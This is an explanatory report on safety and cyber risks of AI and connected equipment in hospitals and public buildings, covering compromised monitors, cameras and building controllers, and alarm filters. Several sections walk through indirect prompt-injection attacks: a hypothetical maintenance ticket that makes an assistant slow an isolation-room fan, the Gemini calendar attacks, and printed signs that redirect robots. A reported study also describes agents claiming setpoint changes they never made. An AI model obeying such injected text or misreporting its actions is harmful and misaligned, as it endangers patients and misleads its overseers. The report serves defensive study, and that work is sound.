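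Contec's first attempts at a repair did not remove the hidden code. A version that CISA received in December 2024 left the network connection off at startup, but the code switched it back on. A patch announced in July 2025 removed networking altogether, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). The patch stops the data leak and the remote control, but nurses can no longer see the patient's readings from the central station.

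The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected to these flaws, but it warned that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. It advised staff to check whether the displayed readings matched the patient's condition. Some hospitals may not know they own the device, because other companies sell it under their own names.

Losing the central display can use up hospital staff time even if no readings are altered. After a cyberattack on a hospital in Versailles in December 2022, the machines in intensive care still worked but were no longer on the network, so the hospital needed more people to watch the screens. The Local's *French hospital cancels operations after cyberattack* (2022) reports that six patients were moved elsewhere, three from intensive care and three from the neonatal unit.

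### Public displays and announcements

An intruder who controls a public display can show a crowd false instructions that appear to come from the operator. On 14 October 2025, intruders broadcast political messages at airports in Kelowna, Victoria and Windsor in Canada and in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. They used the public address systems at all four airports and also the screens at Kelowna and Windsor. Windsor's airport traced the breach to a supplier of cloud-based software, and Victoria's blamed third-party software.

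The messages praised Hamas and attacked Donald Trump, so listeners could tell they did not come from the airport. At Harrisburg, the authorities searched an aircraft as a precaution and found nothing. A believable message could do more damage than a slogan. If a station's screens directed passengers from two full trains to the same narrow platform, or to a closed exit, staff might not realise anything was wrong until a crush had started. The airport intruders caused no such harm, but they had access to channels that would have made it possible.

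Operators can correct a false message on a screen with a spoken announcement only if the intruder doesn't also control the loudspeakers. At Windsor, the breach reached both the screens and the loudspeakers.

### Cameras

Attackers can use a hijacked camera to watch people or to stop guards from seeing them. In July 2026, the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, warned in *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* that Russian state actors were systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries and Ukraine. According to Censys's account of the warning, the intruders wanted to see military transport routes and arms deliveries, and used image recognition software to analyse the footage. Even a petrol station camera could show part of a route.

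A hospital's cameras would show an intruder, for example, when a guard goes on patrol or which entrance nobody watches at night. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Ireland's CCTV cameras vulnerable to hacking, warns global cyber firm* says intruders may also switch cameras off to help with a physical attack. If the hospital uses camera analytics to adjust ventilation, a frozen picture of an empty room could cause the system to reduce airflow while people are inside.

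Attackers take over cameras in large numbers. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026) summarises research by the security company Hunt.io on a campaign in June and July 2026, mostly against cameras in Ukraine and Russia. The attackers exploited software flaws, guessed passwords and generated recovery codes, so an owner who had fixed only one of these weaknesses could still have lost control of the camera.

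A single flaw can affect many customers. A flaw in the systems of Meari, whose cameras many companies sell under their own brands, affected about 1.1 million devices. Another gave a customer who was only trying to control his own DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and microphone, access to about 7,000 belonging to other people. The fault was in DJI's online service, so better passwords would not have protected the other owners. Both cases mainly concern consumer products, but a hospital that manages its cameras through a supplier's cloud also depends on the supplier to ensure that each customer can reach only its own devices.

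### Building controllers

An intruder with write access to a building controller can change temperatures or airflow, and could remove the pressure difference that keeps air in an isolation room from escaping unseen into the corridor.

The refrigeration attacks show how quickly a changed setpoint can have physical effects. In Belgium, the attack of 2 November seems to have begun at around 2 a.m., and Delhaize managers received text messages about rising temperatures at around 4 a.m. One Swedish supermarket found its fridges and freezers set to 50 °C. A butcher in Athens found one of his units set to 150 °C, and a technician needed two hours to regain control. His meat survived, but shops elsewhere lost tons of food.

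The same day, someone raised the temperature and defrost thresholds of cold rooms at three French blood banks to very high values, according to the French Blood Establishment (EFS), which supplies some 1,900 healthcare facilities. The attackers had compromised a supplier of its refrigeration equipment and did not target EFS directly. EFS did not name the supplier. IT Masters Mag's *Ciberataque a proveedor de EFS altera cámaras de frío* reports that Coolworld Rentals, a refrigeration company, confirmed an incident involving remote-monitoring software and blamed a flaw in another company's component. If Coolworld was the supplier, which it has not confirmed, the blood banks were relying on software from a company they may have had no contract with.

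No blood products were lost. The French health ministry credited the blood banks' monitoring and alarm systems and the staff's immediate precautions, according to Khaleej Times' *New cyberattack targets French blood banks days after attack on fridges* (2026). The alarms evidently kept working when the controllers' settings changed. Staff could also move the products to other cold rooms, but a ward full of patients on ventilators would be much harder to move.

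An intruder may also use the controller as an ordinary computer without changing the temperature, which gives the owner little reason to check it. In Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026), the security company SecurityScorecard describes Copeland controllers that sent spam and relayed other people's internet traffic. One in Trinidad and Tobago connected to 10,643 hosts in 17 hours. SecurityScorecard had only low to medium confidence in its overall picture and did not link these intrusions to the spoiled food, but it says such a controller can be abused for weeks or months because no security team watches it.

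### When many devices fail together

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several devices or safeguards at once. Hospitals keep spare monitors and stations have more than one screen, but devices that run the same software may all fail for the same reason. Two well-known events, neither involving AI, show how far such a failure can spread.

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for, in supported versions of Windows, two months earlier. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of 236 National Health Service trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. William Smart, the health service's chief information officer, reported in his *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) that it affected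 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total. That figure understates the disruption because some trusts disconnected working equipment to protect it.

The same program put ransom messages on Deutsche Bahn's departure boards in Germany, although the trains kept running. In June it reached road-safety cameras in the Australian state of Victoria, where officials first counted 55 infected cameras. The cameras were not connected to the internet, but a contractor had accidentally introduced the program during maintenance. The infected hospital scanners, station boards and roadside cameras all ran the same operating system.

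On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its security software to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and in many cases could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Prompt patching would have prevented many WannaCry infections, but in the CrowdStrike outage the computers that received the update promptly were the ones that failed. A hospital therefore can't avoid common-cause failures just by updating everything as fast as possible.

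In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Tully and colleagues used internet scans to see which hospital services stopped responding during the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%). They found 1,098 services that had gone down and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, including access to health records, medical images and fetal monitoring.

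The scans could detect only services visible from outside, so they may have missed failures inside the hospitals. They also could not show whether any patient was harmed. CrowdStrike disputed the findings because the researchers had not confirmed that each affected network ran its software. Given the timing, the outage probably caused most of the disruption, but the count of 759 is an estimate.

Recovery was slow where technicians had to repair computers one at a time, often in person. Spare computers at every nursing station would have been little help to a hospital that morning if they had received the same file.

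## How an AI system can cause harm without any attacker

An AI system can send a harmful command even if no one has attacked it. Its goal may leave something out, or the building may have changed since its developers trained it. The evidence on such errors in building control comes mostly from simulations and one test plant, and none of it comes from a working hospital ward. Hospitals have, however, seen how false alarms affect staff, usually with no AI involved.

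### A goal that omits a safety need

Suppose the hospital installs an optimiser to cut the electricity its fans use. The engineer enters limits for temperature and humidity but nothing about infection. At night, the optimiser halves the airflow to the isolation room. The temperature stays within its limits, so nobody receives a warning.

Fans keep an airborne infection isolation room at low pressure by extracting more air than they supply, and the airflow also dilutes infectious particles in the room, as the Curry International Tuberculosis Center's *Airborne Infection Isolation Rooms (AIIRs)* (2023) explains. If an AI optimiser cuts supply and extraction in proportion, the pressure may stay low enough not to trigger an alarm, even though the air dilutes the particles less.

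Engineers measure dilution in air changes per hour: the volume of air that passes through the room in an hour, divided by the room's own volume. If the incoming air mixes perfectly with the air already there, the number of particles falls exponentially. The time in minutes needed to remove a share *r* of them is

t = 60 × ln(1 / (1 − r)) / air changes per hour

For 99% removal of the particles, *r* is 0.99 and the logarithm is about 4.6, so the wait is 23 minutes at 12 air changes per hour and 46 minutes at 6. Removing 99.9% takes 35 and 69 minutes at the same rates. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2003) publishes a table with the same four values.

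Halving the airflow therefore doubles the wait. A cleaner who still enters after the old wait of 23 minutes breathes air with ten times as many particles as expected, because 10% of them remain instead of 1%.

Real rooms usually take longer to clear, because air rarely mixes perfectly. CDC's table also assumes an empty room, so it describes the wait after an infectious patient has left. If a patient is still there and releases particles at a steady rate, the particle concentration eventually settles at a level inversely proportional to the airflow, so halving the airflow doubles the concentration.

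The optimiser in this example would break an established rule. Design guidelines from 2001, which CDC reprints, set a minimum of 12 air changes per hour for isolation rooms, and energy-saving systems must not compromise either that minimum or the pressure difference. The guidelines allow fewer air changes in an unoccupied room if the air keeps flowing in the same direction and the full rate returns whenever someone uses the room. An optimiser could apply that exception too soon after a patient with tuberculosis goes home, when the hospital's records show an empty room but staff are still waiting for the air to clear. A minimum airflow that the optimiser cannot override would prevent this.

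In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) tested how a language model trades off energy use against fresh air. They simulated four office zones in Tokyo over five summer days. Every five minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 received readings as text and set the fan, a cooling valve and five dampers. They compared GPT-5 with a rule-based controller adapted from Guideline 36, an engineering standard for efficient ventilation control.

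Over three runs, GPT-5 used 6.8–7.4% less electricity than the rule-based controller. In the first run, it also took in 7.8% less outdoor air. It kept carbon dioxide, which builds up when ventilation is poor, at or below the target of 1,000 parts per million (ppm) for 95.0% of occupied time, compared with 97.3% for the rule-based controller. But its highest reading was lower, at 1,033 ppm compared with 1,083 ppm.

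The instructions may explain this pattern. In early trials, GPT-5 tended to hold carbon dioxide near 900 ppm, so the researchers added an upper limit of 1,050 ppm to the 1,000 ppm target. In the first run, GPT-5 then kept the level just below 1,050 ppm. The researchers did not test the effect of these settings separately. A conventional machine-learning controller trained in the same simulation saved 4.5% of energy while taking in more outdoor air than the rule-based controller, so saving energy did not require less fresh air.

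### Invented and stale readings

Language models can also report things about a building that they have not measured. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a real air-handling plant that keeps a test chamber very dry. The agents had to raise either the humidity or the temperature slightly, and they reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. Joo and Kim did not test a conventional controller on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the agents did better than ordinary automation.

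The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes in that time, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the equipment. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the mismatch to the plant. Similarly, a hospital's assistant could tell a nurse that her ward is now set to 22 °C when it has changed nothing.

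This happened more often with some models than with others. With GLM-5.2, one of the largest models that anyone can download and run, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the data available to the agent at that point. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. An unsupported claim can still be true. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two AI judges that scored the claims, but the other judge's scores followed nearly the same pattern from run to run.

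Supplying fresh data may reduce unsupported claims. In two runs, the researchers put the current readings in every prompt and asked again whenever GLM-5.2 answered without checking the plant. In those runs, 31–38% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 47–59% in otherwise similar runs. The runs with fresh data were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

A reading can be wrong before any AI system receives it. In a past incident at the same plant, a humidity reading stuck at 0% triggered a series of equipment stops. The plant's operators also know that one sensor in the chamber reads high, and that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally. An agent does not have any of this information unless someone provides it.

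Joo and Kim measured how much knowledge of a plant helps by replaying the plant's records to four models. The models avoided the most tempting mistake in 60.5% of trials when given only the names, units and quality flags of the data points, and in 80.2% when given a written description of the plant and its known faults. That description would help less against an attacker who falsifies a sensor nobody suspects.

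Smaller models may guess when they lack this kind of knowledge. In the simulated offices, Shioda and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model small enough for a hospital to run on its own server. It used 5.6% more electricity than the rule-based controller and let carbon dioxide reach 1,201 ppm. Further training brought no overall improvement. In its written reasoning for one later decision, the model wrote, "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." Such text is not a dependable record of how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers also tested its forecasts of temperature and carbon dioxide directly. The forecasts were unreliable both before and after the extra training.

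### Drift after the building or the patients change

A model can drift even if nobody alters the building. As air filters clog, the same fan speed moves less air, and a model trained on data from clean filters may overestimate the airflow. The guidelines that CDC reprints require the full rate of air changes until staff replace the filters.

CISA lists drift among the risks of AI in operational technology but gives no measured case, and the experimental evidence is indirect. Neubauer and colleagues describe a language model that detects faults in air-handling units. Extra training raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but even when it named the right fault, its explanation of the cause could be wrong. The model also worked on unfamiliar data from other air-handling units, but each different type of equipment needed separate training. A hospital that replaces its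 chillers therefore can't assume that the old accuracy still applies.

The model can also change while the building stays the same. Neubauer and colleagues point out that suppliers sometimes update the models in their data centres without telling customers, so a hospital's test results from March may not apply to the model its assistant is using in June.

Engineers can record changes to a building, but an AI agent may not look at the record. Joo and Kim gave their agents a tool for searching the plant's operating journal. In 80 diagnosis trials, the agents used it four times, and two of the four models never did. When the researchers then removed the lesson of a past incident from the agents' instructions and left it only in the journal, scores on two tasks fell by 27% and 16%. An agent may just as easily miss a note in the maintenance log that the hospital has fitted new filters.

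### Commands that arrive too late

A correct command can cause harm if it arrives after conditions have changed. Neubauer and colleagues found that language models are too slow for the fastest control loops, and CISA warns that running control software in a cloud can add delay. Both warnings are based on response times rather than on accidents.

Suppose the optimiser is running the isolation room at 6 air changes per hour when an infectious patient leaves, and the command to return to 12 arrives 20 minutes late. In that time, the room gets 2 of the 4.6 air changes it needs to clear 99% of the particles. The remaining 2.6 take another 13 minutes at the full rate, so the room needs 33 minutes instead of 23. If someone entered at 23 minutes, about 7% of the particles would still be in the air.

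Buildings respond slowly, so a late command can be hard to notice. When Joo and Kim's agents succeeded in raising the chamber temperature, it took 57 to 65 minutes to reach the target range. An engineer who checked after ten minutes could not have told from the temperature alone whether the command was late, had never been sent, or was working normally.

### Two controllers that work against each other

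Two commands that are safe separately can cause harm together. Suppose an isolation room has a volume of 40 cubic metres, and its fans supply 500 cubic metres of air an hour and extract 600, so air flows in from the corridor. An optimiser cuts extraction by 10% (to 540) to save electricity, and a comfort agent raises supply by 10% (to 550) to cool a patient who feels warm. After either change alone, the fans would still extract more air than they supply. With both, the flow reverses and infectious air moves into the corridor. Supply and extraction both stay above 12 air changes per hour, so a check on the ventilation rate would not detect the problem.

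Building controllers have long interfered with one another. Shioda and colleagues explain that sending extra air to one warm room changes the pressure in the ducts and the flow available to other rooms. Engineers therefore have to tune each conventional control loop with the others in mind. An AI system adds another controller, possibly from a supplier that has never seen the others' settings.

In the runs on the test plant, agents often tried to change more than one control. A program checked the 61 commands they sent and refused 25. Fifteen of those were for a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change. That number overstates the agents' errors, because nobody had told them which setpoint they could use. Eleven of the 15 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature, so the agents may have been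 acting on sound advice about the equipment. In a hospital, another department could be relying on that second control.

No person changed the plant's settings during these runs, so Joo and Kim did not observe a conflict between an agent and another controller. The plant's earlier records include a series of setpoint changes from outside the server that hosts its AI assistant. This is a real case of several parties writing to the same equipment, but it is not a case of harm.

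### Language models reading heart traces

A language model that summarises a patient's condition could also misread bedside signals. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* reports a test in which five general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each read the same 13 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) five times. The models' classifications of features such as heart rhythm matched an expert consensus 52.3% to 64.9% of the time.

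The models did worst on the part of the trace where signs of a heart attack often appear, and none scored above 41.5% there. Their heart rate estimates were off by an average of 15 to 47 beats per minute. An error of 15 could make a true rate of 130 read as 115, below an alarm limit of 120. The sample was only 13 ECGs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy, so asking a model the same question twice may not reveal a mistake.

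An accuracy figure can make an AI system look more reliable than it is. *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* reports that GPT-4o was right 65.95% of the time when judging whether 928 ECG images showed a heart attack. Only 239 of the images did, so a program that always answered "no heart attack" would have been right 74.2% of the time.

The 2026 evaluation *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* found that ChatGPT-5, which is newer than GPT-4o, was the most accurate of the publicly available general models it tested. It also found that ChatGPT-5 was still below the standard of experts and not safe for clinical use. A model built specifically for ECGs did only slightly better overall.

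AI models can misread medical data when patients differ from those in the training data. In *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a positive reading of a child's ECG from a general model barely changed the probability that the child had the condition. The researchers noted that the models had learned mostly from adult data and text. Age may explain only part of the problem, though, because such models also struggle with adult ECGs.

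All four studies compared the models' answers with reference diagnoses. None connected a model to a bedside monitor, and newer models may do better.

### What an alarm filter removes

Designers make patient monitor alarms sensitive because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. *SigmaMedStat* (2026) cites studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms were false. It also cites a hospital that averaged 350 alarms per patient per day, fewer than 7% of which related to a real change in the patient. Another review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, cites a finding that 88.8% of heart rhythm alarms were false.

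At 350 alarms per patient per day, a unit with 20 patients would produce about 100,000 in two weeks. Suppose that 500 of these are real, and that the hospital installs an AI filter that keeps 99% of real alarms and removes 90% of false ones. False alarms would fall to about 36 per patient per day, which would be a great relief to the nurses. But the filter would still pass 9,950 false alarms along with 495 real ones, so only about 1 in 21 of the alarms that reach the nurses would be real. It would also block 5 real alarms, or roughly one every three days.

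The result depends heavily on what share of the original alarms were real. If 7% were, the same filter would raise that share to over 40% among the remaining alarms, but it would block 70 real alarms instead of 5.

Published filters seem to perform worse than this invented one. In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, which compares methods of predicting patients' readings, the best simulated alarm system cut false alarms by 38.4% compared with thresholds alone and caught 84.6% of real events. The table below applies those rates to the invented unit. The comparison is rough because the simulation used a simplified alarm rule and left out how staff respond.

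| Filter | Real alarms among 100,000 | Real alarms blocked | False alarms passed | Share of passed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Invented filter | 500 | 5 | 9,950 | 4.7% |
| Rates from the simulation | 500 | 77 | about 61,300 | 0.7% |
| Invented filter, more real alarms | 7,000 | 70 | 9,300 | 42.7% |

The filter in *SigmaMedStat* had an area under the curve of 0.822, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen real alarm above a randomly chosen false one about 82% of the time. Any filter as good as the invented one would score at least 0.891 (0.99 × 0.9), so the *SigmaMedStat* filter could not match it at any setting.

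Small error rates also add up when a device makes many decisions. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* considers a wearable heart monitor that wrongly flags 4.7% of heartbeats. At about 100,000 heartbeats a day, one person would get some 4,700 false alarms daily. The researchers estimate that waiting for five abnormal beats in a row before sounding an alarm would cut the number to fewer than 500. However, this rule could miss a shorter episode.

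Some filters remove nearly all alerts. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, the median fell from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5 after researchers removed faulty signals and then applied clinical rules based on the severity and duration of changes in vital signs. Most of the reduction came from the clinical rules. Whether the reduction was safe depends on how many of the removed alerts needed attention.

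An AI monitor can also be more accurate than standard equipment and still interrupt staff more often. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compares the two. The AI monitor raised 364 correct highest-priority alarms and 1 false one, while the standard equipment raised 12 correct and 8 false. However, 361 of the 364 were for a very fast heartbeat, so a few patients may account for most of them. Including lower-priority alarms, the AI monitor raised 2,244 and the standard equipment 601.

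Developers also lack good data on which alarms matter. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, no public dataset routinely records whether an alarm led to treatment. An alarm can be technically correct and still require no action, so a filter trained only to recognise correct readings may keep many alarms that nurses don't want. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* found only limited evidence from prospective use that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

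### Staff who stop checking

False alarms can teach staff to ignore a monitor. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes this in everyday care, without AI. Nurses had trouble telling real alarms from false ones and began to ignore the monitors. Researchers also saw nurses set the alarm limits very high or low, or switch the alarms off. In a survey, 49% of the children's caregivers said they had not heard an alarm during the stay. The alarms did help some patients. One caregiver heard a low-oxygen alarm and called a nurse, who could then increase the supply.

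Alarm fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many alarms, can be fatal. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* cites more than 650 documented patient deaths to which alarm fatigue contributed. That count concerns alarms in general rather than AI. An alarm filter that worked well could reduce such deaths.

Staff may come to trust a good filter too much. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The guidance includes no measurements of either effect.

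In the hypothetical unit, nurses would see the filter pass 495 real alarms in two weeks and might never learn about the 5 it blocked. After a few months without an obvious mistake, a manager could reasonably decide that nobody needs to watch the central station at night. The filter would be as accurate as before, but no one would be there to notice the alarms it blocks.

Building staff could make the same mistake with an agent's reports. In the run where the agent invented five setpoint changes, an engineer who read only its messages would have believed for more than three hours that it was adjusting the temperature. The plant's command log showed that the agent had sent no commands.

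CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. For the isolation room, CDC describes checks that need no software. A smoke trail or a lightweight strip can show which way the air is flowing, if the pressure difference is large enough to move the smoke or strip.

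## Hidden instructions and false sensor data

An attacker who cannot reach a hospital's equipment may still be able to change how it runs by putting instructions in a calendar entry, a maintenance ticket or a sign in front of a camera, where an AI system with write access to the equipment will read them. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the AI system directly. The instructions can influence an agent even though, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out, their source has no authority to direct it. An attacker can also supply false data that contains no instructions, such as a wrong pressure reading, which many defences against prompt injection do not address.

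### Why a language model confuses data with instructions

Building controllers separate commands from data. A BACnet write command has separate fields for the object, the property and the new value, so a controller that stores "open the damper" as the name of a room will not carry it out as a command.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent, in which a program around the model starts a list of messages with the developer's instructions and the user's request. When the model generates a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the same list. The model then generates its next step from the whole list, including anything a stranger wrote in a ticket that the tool has just retrieved.

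Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give a user's words more weight than a tool's output. This makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's text but can't rule it out, because the labels are also just input. Whether a sentence is data or an instruction also depends on what the user asked for, not just on its wording. "Reduce the airflow in room 4" is data if an engineer has asked for a summary of the tickets, but it may be an instruction if she has asked the assistant to carry them out.

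Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text, including one whose developers made security a primary goal. Such agents also keep their written safety rules in that text, so something the model reads later can override them.

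### From a maintenance ticket to a fan

Suppose the hospital lets anyone report a fault through an online form. A visitor reports a broken light near the isolation room and adds a request, worded like a notice from the facilities department, to reduce air extraction there. The next morning, an engineer asks an AI assistant to list the urgent tickets. The ticket tool returns the visitor's text. The model treats the request as part of its task and calls a second tool, which writes to the building management system. The gateway has a valid password, so the controller accepts the command and slows the extraction fan, but the engineer sees only the list of tickets.

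The visitor needed no password and no knowledge of building protocols. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only has to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as an email, a document or a database record. The survey cites benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models. Newer models may resist them more often. The attack on the fan also depends on the assistant being able to both read tickets and change setpoints. If it couldn't change setpoints, the visitor's sentence could only distort the engineer's list.

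*AgentSys* (2026) points out that injected text enters an agent's working memory and can stay there, so the ticket could influence a command the engineer requests an hour later.

### The Gemini calendar attacks

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) carried out this kind of attack on a commercial product, using calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini assistant open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights in a home. They worked only with their own accounts and analysed 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. Most of the other attacks had digital effects, such as deleting calendar events or leaking emails.

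The researchers operated the home devices by sending a calendar invitation whose title contained the instruction. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar agent fetched the titles and passed them to a central model. As instructed, the central model waited until the user typed an everyday word, such as "thanks", and then called the agent that controls home devices.

The delay helped the attack get around a safeguard. Google had already separated the agents, so each one kept its own context and only the central model could start another agent. But the central model had to read the calendar agent's answer to reply to the user, and that answer contained the instruction.

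The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Nassi and colleagues recorded videos of the attacks but did not measure how often they worked. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the same work, notes that a question about the calendar does not always activate the instruction.

The researchers adapted their risk ratings from a standard for car cybersecurity. Each attack's impact is its worst score for financial, operational, safety or privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. The researchers rated opening the windows critical, mainly because someone could then photograph the user at home, and rated attacks on the boiler and the lights high. They rated 10 of the 14 attacks (71%) high or worse, although the paper gives the share as 73%.

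These ratings are for a private user at home. In a hospital, an open window in an isolation room could upset the air pressure that protects people in the corridor, so the safety score would probably be worse.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. It then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, including device control, tightened its handling of web links and added classifiers that look for malicious instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. It said it had rerun the original attacks with many variations and found the defences robust, but it gave no success rates.

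Nassi and colleagues also rescored the attacks assuming that five defences they had chosen were in place, and rated none above medium. They did not test a defended system. The six new likelihood scores average 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six would have moved the window attack from medium back to high.

### Signs and labels in a camera's view

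Instructions can also reach a model through a camera. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can read a sign and treat it as an instruction, whereas a conventional people counter does not interpret written words.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small robotic vehicle. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the right command was to stop, and placed a printed sign on or beside the parked vehicle. The model chose a command based on photographs from the robot's camera. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the robot to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, the corresponding rates were 17%, 54% and 42%.

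In one example, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. A sign also diverted a simulated drone to a dangerous roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always selected the safe roof.

The researchers designed these signs carefully, using a second language model to search for effective wording and an optimiser to choose the colours. For the drone landing, tested on still images, the full method succeeded 73% of the time with GPT-4o. Good wording in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time, and poorly chosen wording in optimised colours 6%. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the model's task and standing instructions and could send it test images, but the attacker did not need access to the vehicle's software or network.

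Printed notes can also change the plans an AI model makes for a robot. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. The models planned from photographs, and no arm carried out the plans. The tests used 20 attack texts, three layouts and three versions of the robot's command. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

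Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o, depending on the command. The models had noticed the notes, since 99.9% of their explanations for successful attacks referred to them. Attacks succeeded less often on Qwen, which seems to be mostly because it ignored text in the scene, so a more prominent note might work better on it.

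GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models, and neither study tested their successors. The equivalent in a station would be a vision-language model that watches a platform and controls the gates. A passenger could hold up an official-looking notice and affect where the crowd goes.

An attacker could also put instructions on a notice or an appliance label. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested such instructions on simulated kitchen robots in *When Prompts Control Robots*. One model call planned the actions of all the robots, and text meant for one robot could affect the others. The researchers inserted the text directly into the robots' observations, without a camera. They treat their success rates as an upper limit because real cameras would misread some labels.

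### Medical-image headers

A medical image also contains text that radiologists may never look at. Files in DICOM, the standard format for scans, have a header with details such as the patient's name, the scanner settings and the position of each slice. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that a session at ECR 2026, the European Congress of Radiology, described these headers as a little-known weakness. An attacker could hide an instruction in one, and a model might treat it as legitimate input.

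If the model only drafts a report, the instruction might make it leave out a disease. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes an experiment with clinical notes and medical images that included this goal. An AI agent could do more, because it can use its user's permissions to order or cancel examinations. A patient might then miss a scan even though nobody had tampered with the scanner. AuntMinnieEurope's account reports no incidents or test results involving headers, so the session is evidence of concern among radiologists, not of how often such an attack would work.

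A header can also mislead a model without containing any instruction. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) asked models to check whether pairs of chest CT series covered the same part of the body. Missing slices can distort the measurement of a growing lung nodule. Avelar removed slices from 60 pairs and added a header summary that falsely reported the pairs as complete.

The false header overturned far more detections when it came after the model's answer than when it came with the image. Claude Haiku 5.5 had detected most of the defects from the images alone. The false header overturned 2% of those detections when it came with the image and 91% when it came after the model had answered. The figures were 43% and 100% for Nemotron-3.5-VL, and 0% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An agent that inspects a scan and then looks up its record would receive the information in the more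 dangerous order.

A plain request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct detections, so the models were not simply giving in to pressure. A late claim that the pair was complete, without the header's values, overturned only 1% of Haiku's detections and 44% of Nemotron's, so the values mattered. A true header that arrived late corrected nearly all of the models' wrong refusals. Haiku was a poor checker when it had only the images, rejecting 55% of the good pairs. The models saw only one cross-section per series, and a person with the full scan might find the defects easier to confirm.

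### False readings, altered images and poisoned training data

A false reading can make equipment act wrongly even if it has no language model. Suppose the isolation room's controller holds the pressure at 8 pascals below the corridor's, and an attacker makes the sensor report a value 6 pascals lower than the truth. The controller receives a reading of 14 pascals below the corridor and slows the extraction fan until the reading returns to 8. The real difference is then 2 pascals, but the display shows 8, and an alarm that uses the same sensor does not sound.

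A filter for malicious text would not catch this attack, because the false value is an ordinary number. A second sensor that the attacker has not altered would reveal the discrepancy. An AI optimiser might also help if it compares the pressure with the fan speeds, but one that accepts the reading unchecked will make the same error as the controller.

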